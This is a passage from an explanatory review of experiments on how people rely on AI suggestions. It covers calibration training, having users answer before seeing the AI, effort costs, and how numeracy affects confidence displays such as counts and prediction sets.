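The trained group's final answers were more accurate than the untrained group's. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer, theirs or the AI's, was given with more confidence, as the researchers had hoped. They rejected fewer of the AI's right answers but accepted its wrong answers about as often as the untrained group did.

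Better use of the AI probably explains little of the gain. The trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's answers, more often than the AI itself, and seeing those answers did not significantly improve the group's accuracy. On the cases where people first disagreed with the AI, the two groups ended up about equally accurate. Although the training had a different purpose, its twenty practice cases with the right answers had apparently taught people to guess incomes better.

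Siding with the more confident party also has a drawback. The trained group made more errors than the untrained one when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Ma, Shi and colleagues therefore advise designers to check the AI's calibration before trying to improve the user's.

### Asking for the user's answer first

People who see the AI's answer first may never form their own view. If they have to answer first, a disagreement with the AI gives them a reason to think again. Cao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which delaying the AI's suggestion, or slowing people down, significantly reduced their acceptance of wrong suggestions.

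People still often over-rely on an AI when they answer before seeing its answer. Everyone in the skin cancer experiment answered first, yet across the four displays they switched to the AI's answer in 46 of the 86 cases where it was wrong and they had disagreed with it. Because nobody saw the AI's answer first, the experiment can't show whether doing so would have led them to follow it even more often.

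Having users answer before they see the AI's answer can't help much when both make the same mistake. When the AI agreed with people's first answer, they changed it in only 6 of 375 cases, and those who kept it became 14 points more confident on average. Someone who guesses wrong and then sees the AI agree is therefore very unlikely to check further.

Committing to an answer could also make people defend it against good advice. In the heart disease experiment, before any confidence figure appeared, people in the first two groups rated their likelihood of accepting the AI's prediction at 5.85 when it matched their guess and 4.00 when it didn't. Some of that gap is reasonable because two matching judgments are usually better evidence than one. But many of these guesses must have been weak, so people may have given them too much weight. An experiment could measure this by varying only whether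 the person or the AI answered first, if it counted both the wrong suggestions people accepted and the right ones they rejected.

Many experiments on confidence displays ask people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, so the same display may work less well in an ordinary chatbot. A user who asks which vitamin interferes with warfarin usually has no answer to give, and would find it tiresome to guess before every reply.

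### Time, effort and numeracy

Counts add almost no work for the user beyond reading a longer sentence. Prediction sets take time to read, but they can also save time by narrowing the choice. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, people classified names considerably faster with sets than without help, but the other two tasks showed no clear difference in speed. Having people explain why they might be wrong was the most tiring remedy. People who did this found the task more complex and mentally demanding than those in the other groups, so it suits high-stakes decisions, such as those about surgery, better than minor ones. People found feedback no less pleasant than having no training, but it raised the number of guesses they had to make from 30 to 50, and it requires questions with known answers.

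Many people struggle with numbers, but these experiments give little information about them. *One in 1,000 Dies*, an article from Goethe University Frankfurt, cites a study of 4,637 American adults in which only 34% could pick out the largest number in an unordered list. Zukerman and Maruf found no effect of numeracy on how a confidence figure changed acceptance, but their participants rated their own skill with numbers fairly high, at about 4.6 out of 6. In an unplanned analysis, Schäfer and colleagues also found no sign that numeracy affected performance.

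Counts could create a new difficulty for people with low numeracy. "180 of 200" and "18 of 20" are both 90%, but someone who looks only at the first number may think the AI did ten times as well in the first case. Using the same total every time, such as 100, would avoid this. A prediction set with two or three answers requires even less arithmetic, because the user can see which answers remain possible without interpreting a probability. Short sets are therefore promising for these users, but Cresswell and colleagues did not measure numeracy, so whether short sets help this group remains untested.
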